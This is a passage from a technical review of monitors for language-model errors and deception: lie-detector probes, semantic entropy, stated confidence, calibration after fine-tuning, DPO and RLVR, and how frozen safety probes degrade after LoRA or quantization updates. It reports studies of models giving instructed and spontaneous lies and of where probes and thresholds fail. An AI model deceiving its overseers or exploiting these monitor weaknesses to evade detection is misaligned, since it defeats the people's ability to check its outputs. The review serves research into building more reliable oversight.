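| Tokens to average over | 0.6% | 0.3% |

These shares depend on how widely each choice was varied, and the Gemma sweep covered only three layers. They also measure the effect of changing the prompt used to train the probe, whereas an operator usually changes the monitored model's prompt. Still, they show that the wording of one instruction can matter far more than the technical choices that take up much of a probe's development.

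The effect was largest on a test that pressures models to contradict facts they know. On that test, the standard pair of prompts gave an AUROC of 0.374, worse than chance, and a pair about dishonesty under pressure gave 0.697. Across ten test sets, the standard pair averaged 0.689 and the best single pair 0.721. Choosing the best pair for each test set raised the average to 0.797, but that choice used the test results.

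Natarajan and colleagues conclude that these probes detect an intention to deceive rather than the content of a statement. If so, the recipe is poorly suited to reliability monitors, because a model can make a mistake without intending to deceive.

### True and false answers under the same persona

Suppose a test compares true answers from a helpful assistant with false answers from a model told to be a flat-earther. A probe that detected only the flat-earther prompt would have an AUROC of 1. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) controlled for this in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*. They collected 8,916 answers from three models, half as a default assistant and half under one of 15 personas whose beliefs contradict the facts, including a medieval physician and a Party member from Orwell's *1984*. They then placed each question's true and false answers after the same persona prompt.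 A probe that detects only the prompt now gives both answers the same score, so its AUROC drops to 0.5.

The table shows results for Llama 3.3 70B. An AUROC above 0.5 means that true answers tend to get higher truthfulness scores than false ones.

| What the probe learned from | Each answer under its own prompt | Both answers under the persona prompt | Compliance test |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements in a chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
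| Truthful and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| Role-play with a motive to deceive | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Honest and dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True and false statements, plus questions with forced wrong answers | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The first five probes scored about equally well in the ordinary comparison, but their scores diverged in the control. The two whose scores barely changed had been trained on true and false replies in the same context, so the prompt carried no information about the label. The probe trained on honest and dishonest instructions, the method that Natarajan and colleagues studied, fell below chance.

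The control resembles a deployed assistant, where one system prompt precedes every answer and the monitor has to rank the answers. A probe that responds mainly to the prompt would raise or lower all the answers' scores together. But the control is harder than deployment in one respect. A flat-earther would hardly ever say that the Earth is round, so the true answer is also improbable and contrary to the prompt. An AUROC of 0.328 suggests that the probe had been responding to one of those properties and scoring it as dishonesty.

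Von Klinski and colleagues built separate tests for such confounders, and the compliance test is the most instructive for reliability monitors. In one example, the prompt asks for the answer to 7 + 6 in square brackets. The right answer, 13, is given in round brackets and a wrong answer, 11, in square ones. Nearly every earlier probe scored the wrong answer that followed the instruction higher. The exception was a probe that ranked answers backwards in the main persona comparison. A probe with this flaw could have begun to flag long correct answers and pass short wrong ones when the pharmacists' team added its line asking for shorter replies. Even the probe trained on plain true and false statements had the flaw, and its training data is close to what someone building an error detector might use.

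The last row of the table shows their fix. They added yes/no questions to the training data for which the system prompt dictates the factually wrong answer, supplied both answers, and labelled each by whether it was true. They acknowledge that this almost guaranteed passing the compliance test, because the obedient answer is false in the new examples. The persona result is stronger evidence, since the training data contained no personas. The AUROC also stayed at 0.900 or above on Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B.

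Other confounders probably remain. On Gemma 4, the probe based on "Did you lie?" was nearly perfect on all three confounder tests but had an AUROC of 0.171 under the shared persona prompt. The study also discarded every question that the default assistant got wrong. It therefore shows that a probe can recover facts that a model knows and is contradicting, but not whether the same probe would detect that the model doesn't know the answer.

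### Lies that nobody asked for

Telling a model to answer falsely is an easy way to collect false answers. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) found in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* that a detector can do very well on such answers and miss nearly all other false answers. Their probe for Llama 3.3 70B had an overall AUROC of 0.98, but only 122 of the 2,928 deceptive replies in the test data were spontaneous, meaning the model gave them without an added instruction to deceive. A probe that ranked the instructed lies perfectly and the spontaneous ones at chance would also score 0.98.

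For instructed deception, the detector scored the deceptive reply above the truthful reply to the same scenario 90% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the training data. For spontaneous deception, it did so 53% to 72% of the time. At the threshold in use, the detector flagged 9% of spontaneous lies from the 8-billion-parameter Llama and 2% from the 70-billion-parameter one.

Hollinsworth and colleagues don't take this as strong evidence that the detector is broken, because many of the lies it missed were subtle. In one, the model tells a religious leader about a security failure in almost the same words as the truthful reply. A low score there may be due as much to a questionable "lie" label as to a fault in the detector.

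Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, found a smaller gap with Llama-3.1-70B. In the spontaneous scenarios, the model had a reason to deceive but was not told to. In the best setup, a probe trained on instructed deception had an AUROC of 0.918 on spontaneous deception, compared with 0.981 for a probe trained on spontaneous examples. The probe trained on spontaneous deception reached 0.999 on instructed deception. The directions for the two kinds of deception had a cosine of about 0.5, where chance would give about 0.01, so they partly overlap.

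A finer classifier, trained on instructed examples to tell fabrication, omission and honesty apart, did much worse. It recognised 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of omissions, but classified almost all honest replies as honest. Hollinsworth and colleagues also saw missed cases with few false alarms.

A monitor can perform worse partly because its threshold no longer suits the model. Cooney and colleagues compared models prompted to lie with models fine-tuned to hide something. For probes trained on honest and deceptive instructions, median AUROC was 0.91 on the prompted models and 0.75 on the fine-tuned ones. Balanced accuracy, the average of the true-positive and true-negative rates, fell from 0.85 to 0.52, barely above guessing. The scores still carried some information, but almost all of it was lost when they applied the threshold, which was set to flag 1% of ordinary assistant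 replies. They trained a new probe for each model, so an outdated probe did not cause the drop.

The parallel with reliability monitors is only an analogy, but it suggests training them on the model's own mistakes, graded by someone who knows the right answers, rather than on wrong answers the model was told to give. A probe trained on those wrong answers may learn to recognise the instruction. The model's own mistakes take longer to collect but are closer to what the monitor has to catch.

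### Token probabilities and sampled answers

Output-based scores also depend on the prompt, and the evidence here concerns errors directly. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) kept each answer and its correctness label fixed and changed only the text before the answer. They tested all 20 combinations of five open models and four question-answering datasets. The models first answered a prompt that asked for a best guess and the probability that it was right. Kim and Kang then computed the length-normalised probability of each answer after that prompt and after the question alone.

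The average score was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 under the original prompt, so a threshold that suited one context would be useless in the other. The ranking also changed, which resetting the threshold can't fix. AUROC rose in all 20 combinations, from an average of 0.568 to 0.757.

Most of the improvement came from the instruction to give only a short guess. Moving the marker "Answer:" from the user's message to the model's reply alone lowered AUROC slightly, to 0.549. Adding the instruction brought it to about 0.72, even without a request for confidence. One plausible reason is that the model tends to answer a bare question with a full sentence, so it gives a correct one-word answer a low probability because of its form.

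This experiment isolates how a prompt change affects scoring. If the pharmacists' team takes the shortcut of logging answers and later computing their probabilities without the system prompt, it is running a different monitor from the one it tested.

Semantic entropy also depends on wording, because the samples usually all come from a single phrasing of the question. If one phrasing of the sotorasib question always produces "G12C" and another always produces "G12D", each has a semantic entropy of zero, even though the model's answer is uncertain. Pooling equal numbers of samples from both phrasings gives an entropy of ln 2, or 0.69 nats.

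Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping from Meaning*, tested this idea on GPT-3.5, with a language model grading the answers. The "calibration" they report is measured by AUROC. On trivia questions, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.801 with twelve samples from one phrasing and 0.831 with three samples from each of four phrasings. Six samples, each from a different phrasing, did about as well (0.803) as twelve from one phrasing. The gains were smaller on a second set of questions, taken from web searches. Varying the system message or adding irrelevant tokens also helped without reducing accuracy, but paraphrasing helped most.

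They also compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B, using a score based on how widely the sampled answers spread in meaning:

| Model and questions | Twelve samples from one phrasing | Two samples from each of six phrasings |
|---|---|---|
| Base, trivia | 0.875 | 0.881 |
| Chat, trivia | 0.792 | 0.836 |
| Base, web searches | 0.778 | 0.779 |
| Chat, web searches | 0.681 | 0.731 |

Paraphrasing barely helped the base model but recovered part of the chat model's deficit. To see why, Cox and colleagues calculated how much of the variance in the answers lay between phrasings. With six samples from each of two phrasings, random sampling alone would produce a share of about 17%. On trivia, the share was 34% for the base model and 38% for the chat model. The researchers suggest that post-training made the chat model depend more on exact wording. However, the difference is small, shrank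 to less than one percentage point with six phrasings, and comes from one pair of models released in 2023.

Switching to paraphrases itself calls for a new threshold. The entropy of the pooled answers is never lower than the average entropy of the separate phrasings, so the old threshold would flag at least as many doubtful cases as before, and usually more correct answers too.

### Stated confidence

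A prompt can change a model's stated confidence without raising the confidence implied by its token probabilities. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* describes a test that places short cues before the question.

In this 2026 paper, cues that conveyed criticism or approval consistently raised the confidence that models reported and weakened its link to their internal probabilities. Telling the models to match their reported confidence to those probabilities had no significant effect. A user's tone could therefore lower a monitor's uncertainty scores and reduce the number of flags, even if the operator changed nothing.

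Neutral rewording does less harm. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) measured the robustness of stated confidence over four question sets. Robustness averaged 0.986 after changes to the prompt asking for the answer and 0.913 after changes to the prompt asking for the confidence. Models with 32 billion parameters or fewer were less consistent. *Look It Up* (2025) compared two equivalent requests for a confidence between 0 and 1, using GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet on 100 questions. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.84 to 0.88.

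High correlations between confidence scores under different prompts suggest that the ranking of answers is largely preserved, but the scores may still have shifted by a constant, which would change which answers pass a fixed threshold. The simplest protection is to treat the confidence request as part of the monitor and keep its wording fixed when the rest of the prompt changes.

### Is it the probe or the representation that changes?

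The probes may have failed because they learned something that usually accompanies truth, such as obedience or an honest role, while a steadier signal of truth lies elsewhere in the activations. Or the model may represent truth differently in a new context, leaving no steady signal that a linear probe could detect.

A toy example in which each activation is two numbers shows why this matters for retraining. In an ordinary conversation, right answers are at (2, 1) and wrong ones at (−2, −1). In a role-play, the first number changes sign, so right answers are at (−2, 1) and wrong ones at (2, −1). A probe fitted to ordinary conversations has weights proportional to (2, 1). With weights of (2, 1), it scores right answers 5 and wrong ones −5 in ordinary conversations, but −3 and 3 in the role-play. Training on both contexts moves the weights to (0, 1), which ranks the answers correctly in both,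 though with a smaller gap between their scores.

Without the second number, a right answer in an ordinary conversation and a wrong answer in the role-play both have the value 2, so the same activation has opposite labels. More training data cannot fix this. Even if other parts of the activation reveal the role-play, a linear probe can use them only to raise or lower its scores, but it needs to reverse them. The operator would need a separate probe for each kind of context, or a nonlinear probe.

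The evidence on system prompts suggests that the flaw is in the probe. Von Klinski and colleagues changed the probe's training data and found a direction that still worked under personas absent from that data, on questions where the persona's beliefs contradicted the facts. One of their models was Gemma 3 27B, the model in which Lampinen and colleagues saw factuality reverse.

The question is still open for long conversations. The opposite-day data may have failed because it contained only one kind of unusual prompt. But another experiment by Lampinen and colleagues hints that the model itself changes. In an empty context, pushing Gemma's activations along a certain direction made it answer "yes" more often. After the chakra conversation, the same push made it answer "no" more often, while after the consciousness conversation it had much the same effect as in the empty context. A natural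 next test would be to run the probe trained on forced wrong answers on the replayed conversations. Von Klinski and colleagues used single exchanges and leave longer ones to future work.

Training a probe on varied prompts helps only if each prompt comes with both right and wrong answers. The reasoning template that Salem and colleagues tested may have made errors more common, and a probe trained on a simple mixture of such templates could improve its results by recognising the template. Balancing right and wrong answers within each prompt removes that shortcut. The test set should also contain prompts and conversations that the training set lacks, because new questions under familiar prompts would not have exposed any of these failures.

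If the representation reverses in some conversations, an operator could copy the question and answer into an empty context and run the probe there, where the factuality direction worked. This requires another pass through the model, and it fails when the question depends on earlier messages, such as ones listing a patient's other medicines. It would also work poorly for token probabilities, which ranked answers much better under the prompt that produced them.

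## Comparisons of uncertainty scores before and after post-training

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, cite OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 for the finding that pretrained models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, and that instruction tuning and RLHF harm their calibration even when accuracy improves. They also looked for calibration figures in the public reports on nine newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found none.

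In a multiple-choice test, one token contains the whole answer. The pharmacists' assistant writes sentences, and there are many ways to word the same answer, so calibrated token probabilities don't guarantee calibrated confidence in the claim a sentence makes.

### Why pretraining can calibrate confidence in meanings

In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sample many answers to a question, group them by meaning, and define semantic confidence as the share of answers in the largest group. A model is semantically calibrated if, on questions where this share is 70%, its most common answer is right 70% of the time.

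Pretraining does not aim for this. It minimises cross-entropy, the average negative log-probability that the model assigns to real text. But miscalibration makes that loss higher than it needs to be. Suppose that on some group of questions the most common answer has a confidence of 0.7 but is right only 60% of the time. If the model lowered that answer's probability to 0.6 and raised the alternatives in proportion, its average loss on these questions would fall by

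0.6 ln(0.6/0.7) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.3) = 0.023 nats

Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense if and only if no such remapping of its confidence would reduce its loss. They then assume that pretraining finds any improvement that is easy to learn.

How easily the model can learn this adjustment depends on how well it can predict the meaning of its own answer. The model writes one token at a time, so making "Paris" answers less likely may require changing the probability of an opening word such as "The" or "It's". To do that, it must estimate how likely its answer is to have each possible meaning before it writes anything. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a small additional circuit could make the adjustment if the model had this information. They do not prove that training would find the circuit, so the argument as a whole remains a conjecture, with only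 this step proved.

The argument fails for reinforcement learning, which maximises a reward instead of minimising cross-entropy. Suppose a model can't tell 100 questions apart, and the right answer is A for 60 of them and B for the other 40. Cross-entropy is lowest when the model answers A 60% of the time. If a right answer earns one point, a model that answers A with probability p earns 0.6p + 0.4(1 − p) = 0.4 + 0.2p on average, which is highest at p = 1. The model then gives A a probability of 100%, although A is right for 60% of the questions.

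Preference training can have a similar effect. According to *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025), the optimal model under RLHF or DPO raises people's preferences to a power, typically the 10th or the 100th. If 60% of people prefer one of two answers, the 10th power gives that answer a 98% probability. Sampling at a temperature of 0.1 would sharpen the odds just as much.

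When a model uses chain-of-thought reasoning, working through a problem before answering, a different step fails. On a hard mathematics problem, the model usually has to do the work before it can determine its final answer, so it can't adjust its first tokens to that answer.

### Tests on pretrained and instruction-tuned models

Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 experiments on models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The questions came from two factual datasets, TriviaQA and the harder SimpleQA, and two mathematical ones, GSM8K (school arithmetic) and OpenMathInstruct-2 (mostly competition problems). They asked the models to answer with a short phrase, a full sentence or, in mathematics, step-by-step reasoning, and drew 50 answers per question at temperature 1.

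Nearly all the pretrained models were well calibrated when they answered without reasoning. This held for models with a billion parameters or fewer, and for both phrases and sentences. More accurate models were not better calibrated.

Many instruction-tuned models were miscalibrated, usually because they were overconfident. The cleanest comparison is between the pretrained Mistral-7B, a version after supervised fine-tuning, and a version after further training with DPO. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, while the other two, which were trained with cross-entropy, were better calibrated. This fits the theory, though the comparison covers only one base model.

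Reasoning made calibration poor in mathematics, but pretrained models erred by being underconfident. If 30 of 50 solutions reach the right answer and the rest scatter across different wrong answers, the confidence is 0.6, even though the most common answer is almost always right in such cases. Instruction-tuned models that reasoned were underconfident on GSM8K and overconfident on the harder problems.

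The team also tested the mechanism more directly. They trained small LoRA adapters to produce a pretrained model's final answers straight from the question, with no reasoning or full sentence in between. Across five Qwen2.5 models and three answer styles, calibration was worse where the adapter matched the model's own answers poorly. But most of the poor matches came from the reasoning style, so the test can't fully separate this mechanism from other effects of reasoning.

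An operator of a pretrained model could treat the share of agreeing samples as the probability that the answer is right, without fitting a calibration mapping, if these results hold for the operator's questions. Doing so is unsafe for post-trained models, which most operators serve. The results are also limited to sampling at temperature 1 and to familiar kinds of question. Nakkiran and colleagues expect miscalibration on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, because its questions differ from typical training text.

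### Which stage of training narrows the answers

*The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) measures, mainly on TruthfulQA, how often ten sampled answers all fall into one group, which leaves semantic entropy at zero. This happened on 1.0% of questions for the pretrained Qwen3-14B and 28.5% for the instruction-tuned version. In the Mistral lineage that Nakkiran and colleagues studied, the rate was 0.0% after pretraining, 1.5% after supervised fine-tuning and 4.0% after DPO. Tulu 3, another recipe that included DPO, reached only 0.5%.

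Liu concludes that DPO causes the collapse, but rates this low in two lineages are weak evidence for a general rule. The grouping method also compared pairs of adjacent words, so it could count ten wordings of one answer from a pretrained model as different answers. This would exaggerate the contrast with a tuned model that writes more uniformly.

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) attributes much of the loss to supervised fine-tuning. In one line of models trained to reason, only 36% of the original diversity of meaning on GSM8K remained after that stage. Reinforcement learning applied directly to the pretrained model kept a median of 94% across tasks. The two studies used different models, tasks and measures, so they don't contradict each other outright, but neither supports the claim that the same stage always causes the loss. Losing diversity isn't necessarily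 bad for a monitor, because the reasoning model got 92% of the GSM8K problems right, and samples that are mostly right should agree.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) rewards a model when an automatic check finds its answer correct. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) applied it to Qwen3-8B and measured the model's confidence on competition mathematics. Average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98 during training, and its variance fell from 0.006 to about 0.001. Overconfidence, measured as ECE restricted to bins where confidence exceeds accuracy, rose from 0.312 to 0.362. They define confidence as the product of all token probabilities, which could hardly reach 0.88 over a long solution, so these values probably come from a different calculation. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) likewise found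 that the entropy of the first token fell steadily during reinforcement learning.

### Fine-tuning on the monitor's own task

Hu and colleagues studied a change closer to the one the pharmacists' team made. They fine-tuned each of three instruction-tuned models (Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-3B and Mistral-7B) on 2,500 questions from one question set, either TriviaQA, NQ-Open (real Google searches) or SQuAD (questions about a supplied passage). They then tested each model on about 2,000 other questions from the same set, and GPT-5-mini graded the answers. They compared three adapter methods (LoRA and two variants, DoRA and PiSSA) and also ran full fine-tuning once for each of the nine combinations of model and question set.

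With the adapters, accuracy rose by 2.6 to 6.1 percentage points on TriviaQA, 0.4 to 3.1 on NQ-Open and 0.1 to 1.6 on SQuAD. AUROC often rose much more. The table shows the smallest and largest changes across the nine combinations, in hundredths of AUROC, with the adapter results averaged over the three methods.

| Score | Adapters | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | +0.9 to +10.4 | +5.4 to +14.2 |
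| SelfCheckGPT (how many samples support the main answer) | +1.9 to +14.2 | +2.5 to +16.4 |
| Degree of uncertainty (how closely the samples are connected) | 0.0 to +11.7 | +0.8 to +14.6 |
| Sequence probability | +1.3 to +11.2 | +4.5 to +12.8 |
| Perplexity (length-normalised probability) | +0.9 to +10.0 | +0.4 to +11.1 |
| Mean token entropy | −3.9 to +8.7 | −3.5 to +10.6 |
| Predictive entropy (negative average log-probability) | −5.0 to +5.4 | −1.1 to +8.7 |

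Scores based on agreement or probability improved in almost every case, while the two entropy scores sometimes got worse. On TriviaQA, the gains persisted when Hu and colleagues sampled at temperatures of 0.6 and 0.8 and when they changed the adapter size.

Linear probes gave mixed results, even though Hu and colleagues trained a new one for every version of each model. On TriviaQA, AUROC rose in all nine combinations of model and adapter, though outside Llama most gains were about 0.01 or less. On NQ-Open, it fell in all nine, by roughly 0.01 to 0.05. A team running a probe alongside semantic entropy could therefore see one monitor improve and the other get worse after the same update.

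A higher AUROC did not always mean a better trade-off between precision and recall. After LoRA fine-tuning, SelfCheckGPT's AUROC on Llama's trivia answers rose from 0.859 to 0.873, but the area under its precision-recall curve fell from 0.794 to 0.746. One reason is that the fine-tuned model makes fewer errors, which tends to lower precision.

Refusals may account for some of the gains. The original Llama model refused 106 of 1,805 NQ-Open questions, and the LoRA version refused only 3. Hu and colleagues excluded refusals, so about a hundred questions counted only after fine-tuning. If the fine-tuned model answered those questions wrongly and with high uncertainty scores, AUROC would rise even if the scores for all the other questions stayed the same. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) reports a similar shift, in which models attempt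 far more questions after RLVR. But refusals can't explain all the gains. Mistral refused only one of 2,000 trivia questions before fine-tuning, and the AUROC of its semantic entropy still rose by 0.096 on average.

### Does less variable length explain the gains?

Hu and colleagues attribute the gains to more uniform answers, which they measure by the standard deviation of answer length. To test whether prompting could achieve the same thing, they put examples of short answers in the original Llama model's prompt.

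| Questions | Version | Mean length (tokens) | Standard deviation of length | AUROC of semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-Open | Original | 11.9 | 5.0 | 0.701 |
| NQ-Open | With example answers | 10.9 | 9.0 | 0.675 |
| NQ-Open | LoRA | 5.3 | 1.8 | 0.741 |
| TriviaQA | Original | 7.1 | 4.3 | 0.815 |
| TriviaQA | With example answers | 5.9 | 4.4 | 0.807 |
| TriviaQA | LoRA | 4.7 | 1.6 | 0.853 |
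| SQuAD | Original | 9.3 | 4.7 | 0.715 |
| SQuAD | With example answers | 4.2 | 2.4 | 0.767 |
| SQuAD | LoRA | 6.0 | 2.9 | 0.805 |

SQuAD was the only dataset where the examples made length less variable, and the only one where they improved AUROC. Hu and colleagues conclude that variability in length matters rather than average length.

The control is weaker than that conclusion suggests. On NQ-Open the examples barely shortened the answers, so this case can't rule out an effect of average length. The longest answer there also went from 20 to 39 tokens, which suggests the two runs had different length limits. A higher limit could itself have increased the variability. On SQuAD, LoRA had a higher AUROC than the prompt even though its answer lengths varied more. The standard deviation also measures variation across answers to different questions, whereas semantic entropy depends on differences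 among answers to the same question.

More uniform lengths should improve sequence probability because length affects the score regardless of correctness. If every token has a probability of 0.9, each one adds 0.105 nats to the negative log-probability. A standard deviation of 5.0 tokens in length then spreads the scores by 0.53 nats, while a standard deviation of 1.8 spreads them by only 0.19. Perplexity already corrects for length, so it should gain less. It did in all six cases on TriviaQA and NQ-Open, but on SQuAD it gained more than sequence probability for two of the three models. Length variation therefore probably explains some of the gains, but not all of them.

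On SQuAD, example answers alone provided more than half of LoRA's improvement in semantic entropy. They also raised the AUROC of mean token entropy from 0.638 to 0.770, higher than with any of the adapters. When the answer is in a supplied passage, operators therefore have reason to try a better prompt before fine-tuning a model to improve monitoring.

### Worse calibration with better ranking

The GPT-4 finding and the results of Hu and colleagues seem to conflict, but calibration and ranking can move in opposite directions. Suppose a model answers 100 questions before and after an update, and gets 70 right each time:

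| | More confident half | Less confident half | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | confidence 0.80, 40 of 50 right | confidence 0.60, 30 of 50 right | 0 | 0.62 |
| After | confidence 0.99, 45 of 50 right | confidence 0.90, 25 of 50 right | 0.245 | 0.74 |

The updated model is badly overconfident, but its confidence separates right from wrong answers better than before. A monitor that flags confidence below 0.7 caught 20 of the 30 errors before the update and none after it. With a threshold of 0.95, it would catch 25.

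Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026) found a milder version of this in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*. They converted semantic entropy into a confidence score, exp(−SE), which is 1 when all samples agree and 0.41 for the sotorasib question. After RLVR, Llama-3.1-8B's average ECE over four question sets rose from 0.173 to 0.186, while its average AUROC rose from 0.747 to 0.767.

The results differed between familiar and unfamiliar questions, which the averages don't show. On HotpotQA, the source of the training questions, ECE fell from 0.295 to 0.257 and AUROC rose from 0.705 to 0.809. On NQ-Open, which was not in the training data, ECE rose from 0.119 to 0.169 and AUROC fell from 0.736 to 0.696. Hu and colleagues tested only on the kind of question they had trained on. If the pharmacists fine-tune their assistant on the hospital's documents, they can't assume that a monitor will improve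 on questions about other subjects.

The two bodies of research also study different training steps. The calibration studies mostly compare a pretrained model with one that has had preference training or reinforcement learning. Hu and colleagues started with models that had already been post-trained and added supervised training with cross-entropy, the loss that the semantic-calibration theory relies on. This added training might even repair some of the earlier damage to calibration, but their experiments can't show whether it does because they measured ranking, not calibration.

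### What happens to the old threshold

None of these comparisons applies a threshold from the old model to the new one. Hu and colleagues split answers into confident and unconfident at each model's own median score. The reported averages do suggest which way an old threshold would fail.

A monitor whose threshold was set before preference training or RLVR would probably flag too few answers afterward. In the Mistral lineage that Liu measured, mean token entropy fell from 1.175 nats after pretraining to 1.055 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.776 after DPO. In the RLVR experiment by Ma and colleagues, a confidence threshold of 0.9 would have been just above the average confidence at the start of training. By the end, it would have been more than two standard deviations below the average, so a monitor would have flagged few answers.

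In-domain fine-tuning can have the same effect by shortening answers. On NQ-Open, LoRA cut Llama's average answer from 11.9 tokens to 5.3. At a probability of 0.9 per token, the summed negative log-probability would fall from 1.26 to 0.56 even if the model were no more accurate. A monitor with a fixed threshold could then flag fewer answers, and an operator might take this as proof that the fine-tuning had worked.

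The same uncertainty score can mean something different after post-training. *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (2026) reports that a given increase in token entropy was associated with a nearly three times larger increase in the diversity of meanings in instruction-tuned models than in pretrained ones. A token-entropy threshold chosen on a pretrained model could therefore let through answers that vary much more in meaning when it is applied to the instruction-tuned version.

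### Training that rewards calibrated or varied answers

Some recent methods train the model to make its uncertainty easier to read. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) describes one of them, RLCR, which asks the model for a confidence q between 0 and 1 with each answer. The reward is 1 − (q − 1)² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one. A wrong answer therefore receives −0.81 if the confidence is 0.9, but only −0.04 if it is 0.2. If an answer is right with probability p, the average reward is highest when q = p.

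Ma and colleagues argue that combining accuracy and calibration in one reward makes the two goals interfere. When a model is overconfident, training steps that improve its accuracy also tend to raise its confidence, while calibration requires lower confidence. Their method, DCPO, applies the correctness reward to the reasoning tokens and a separate calibration reward to the tokens that state the confidence. Across five mathematics benchmarks, it cut Qwen3-8B's ECE from 0.435 to 0.128 and matched the accuracy of ordinary RLVR.

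Both methods improve the stated confidence that an operator can monitor, but this score remains sensitive to the prompt and to wording. Yu and colleagues found that an RLCR-trained model's stated confidence could differ considerably between responses that gave the same answer.

Their own method, Calibration with Semantic Reward (CSR), does not use stated confidence. During training, it samples eight answers per question and adds an agreement reward to the usual correctness reward. For a right answer, the agreement reward is the share of the other samples that agree with it. For a wrong answer, it is the share that disagree. Suppose four of the eight answers give the right sotorasib target, three give the same wrong one and one gives a different wrong one. The agreement reward is 3/7 for each right answer, 5/7 for each of the three matching wrong answers and 1 for the remaining answer. Without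 the correctness reward, accuracy fell to about 3%.

The table gives averages over HotpotQA, which supplied the training questions, and three other question sets. Each cell shows ECE and then AUROC.

| Model | Original | RLVR | RLCR | CSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.173 / 0.747 | 0.186 / 0.767 | 0.163 / 0.702 | 0.108 / 0.834 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.259 / 0.788 | 0.258 / 0.782 | 0.199 / 0.703 | 0.111 / 0.868 |
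| Mistral-7B | 0.201 / 0.743 | 0.206 / 0.748 | 0.184 / 0.675 | 0.130 / 0.805 |

RLCR improved calibration but made ranking worse on all three models, so an operator who checked only ECE would have picked a poorer monitor. The comparison with CSR isn't entirely even, because RLCR's scores come from a single answer and CSR's from sixteen. The original, RLVR and CSR columns use the same procedure, and CSR is clearly the best of the three. CSR also reduces the number of samples needed for monitoring. On HotpotQA, Llama's AUROC was higher with eight samples after CSR than with 32 before it. However, CSR's accuracy on that set was 27.0%, compared with 30.8% for RLVR.

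Li, Dai and Li (2026), in *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection*, also target errors that a model repeats. On SQuAD, about 12% of Llama-3-8B's wrong answers were identical in all ten samples. They fine-tuned models on several phrasings of each right answer, expecting that a model that varied its wording would also vary the meaning of its answers when it lacked the knowledge to answer correctly. At a threshold that passed 80% of right answers, semantic entropy missed 33.7% of the errors on NQ-Open before this fine-tuning and 19.0% afterwards. On SQuAD, it missed 30.3% before and 22.4% afterwards.

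This seems to contradict Hu and colleagues, who attribute better detection to more uniform answers. Semantic entropy ignores wording if it groups answers by meaning well, so both kinds of training can help if they widen the gap between how much sampled answers disagree when the model is wrong and how much they disagree when it is right. Ordinary fine-tuning also raised AUROC in eight of the nine cases Li and colleagues tested, and in two of them it did better than fine-tuning on varied phrasings.

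Their results show why AUROC should be read alongside accuracy. On TriviaQA, ordinary fine-tuning raised the AUROC of Qwen2.5-7B from 0.732 to 0.803 but lowered its accuracy from 58.8% to 48.0%. Some of the AUROC gain may come from new errors that are easy to detect. The DPO version of their method reached an AUROC of 0.807 with no change in accuracy.

Training for varied answers raised semantic entropy for both right and wrong answers. A threshold set before this training would therefore flag more right answers, whereas the likely failure after preference training is to miss more wrong ones. Li and colleagues also report that semantic entropy from the fine-tuned model can predict errors made by the original model. An operator could keep serving the original model and use the fine-tuned copy only as a monitor. That monitor would need its own threshold, and it could go out of date whenever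 the served model changed.

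## Tests of frozen probes on updated models

Hu and colleagues trained a new probe for every version of each model. Two other studies from 2026 kept the probes frozen and changed the model. Both used safety probes, so their results apply to reliability monitors only by analogy.

### Ranking after twelve kinds of update

Duan trained probes on the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B for four tasks. The tasks are detecting harmful requests, detecting personal data in a prompt (the privacy monitor), separating high-stakes from low-stakes situations in prompts built from templates, and separating unsafe prompts from safe ones that sound unsafe (refusal-compliance).

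Each probe is a logistic regression on the activation at the prompt's last token. Duan trained probes at six layers, five times each on random 85% samples of the training data, and applied them unchanged after each of twelve updates. Five updates were quantizations. Three were LoRA adapters, trained on general instructions, on refusals and on rewriting text to remove personal data. Three more were the same adapters merged into the weights, and the last was a QLoRA adapter trained on safety data. This design gives 2,880 combinations, or "cells", but three quantized formats were unavailable for Gemma, which left 2,520.

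Before the main run, Duan set two criteria for failure. A cell has a "big drop" if AUROC falls by at least 0.05, and an "operational failure" if AUROC ends below 0.70.

| Update | Cells | Big drop | AUROC below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| INT8 and NF4 | 480 | 1.5% | 0% |
| GPTQ and AWQ | 240 | 3.3% | 0% |
| W8A8 | 120 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| Merged LoRA | 720 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
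| QLoRA | 240 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

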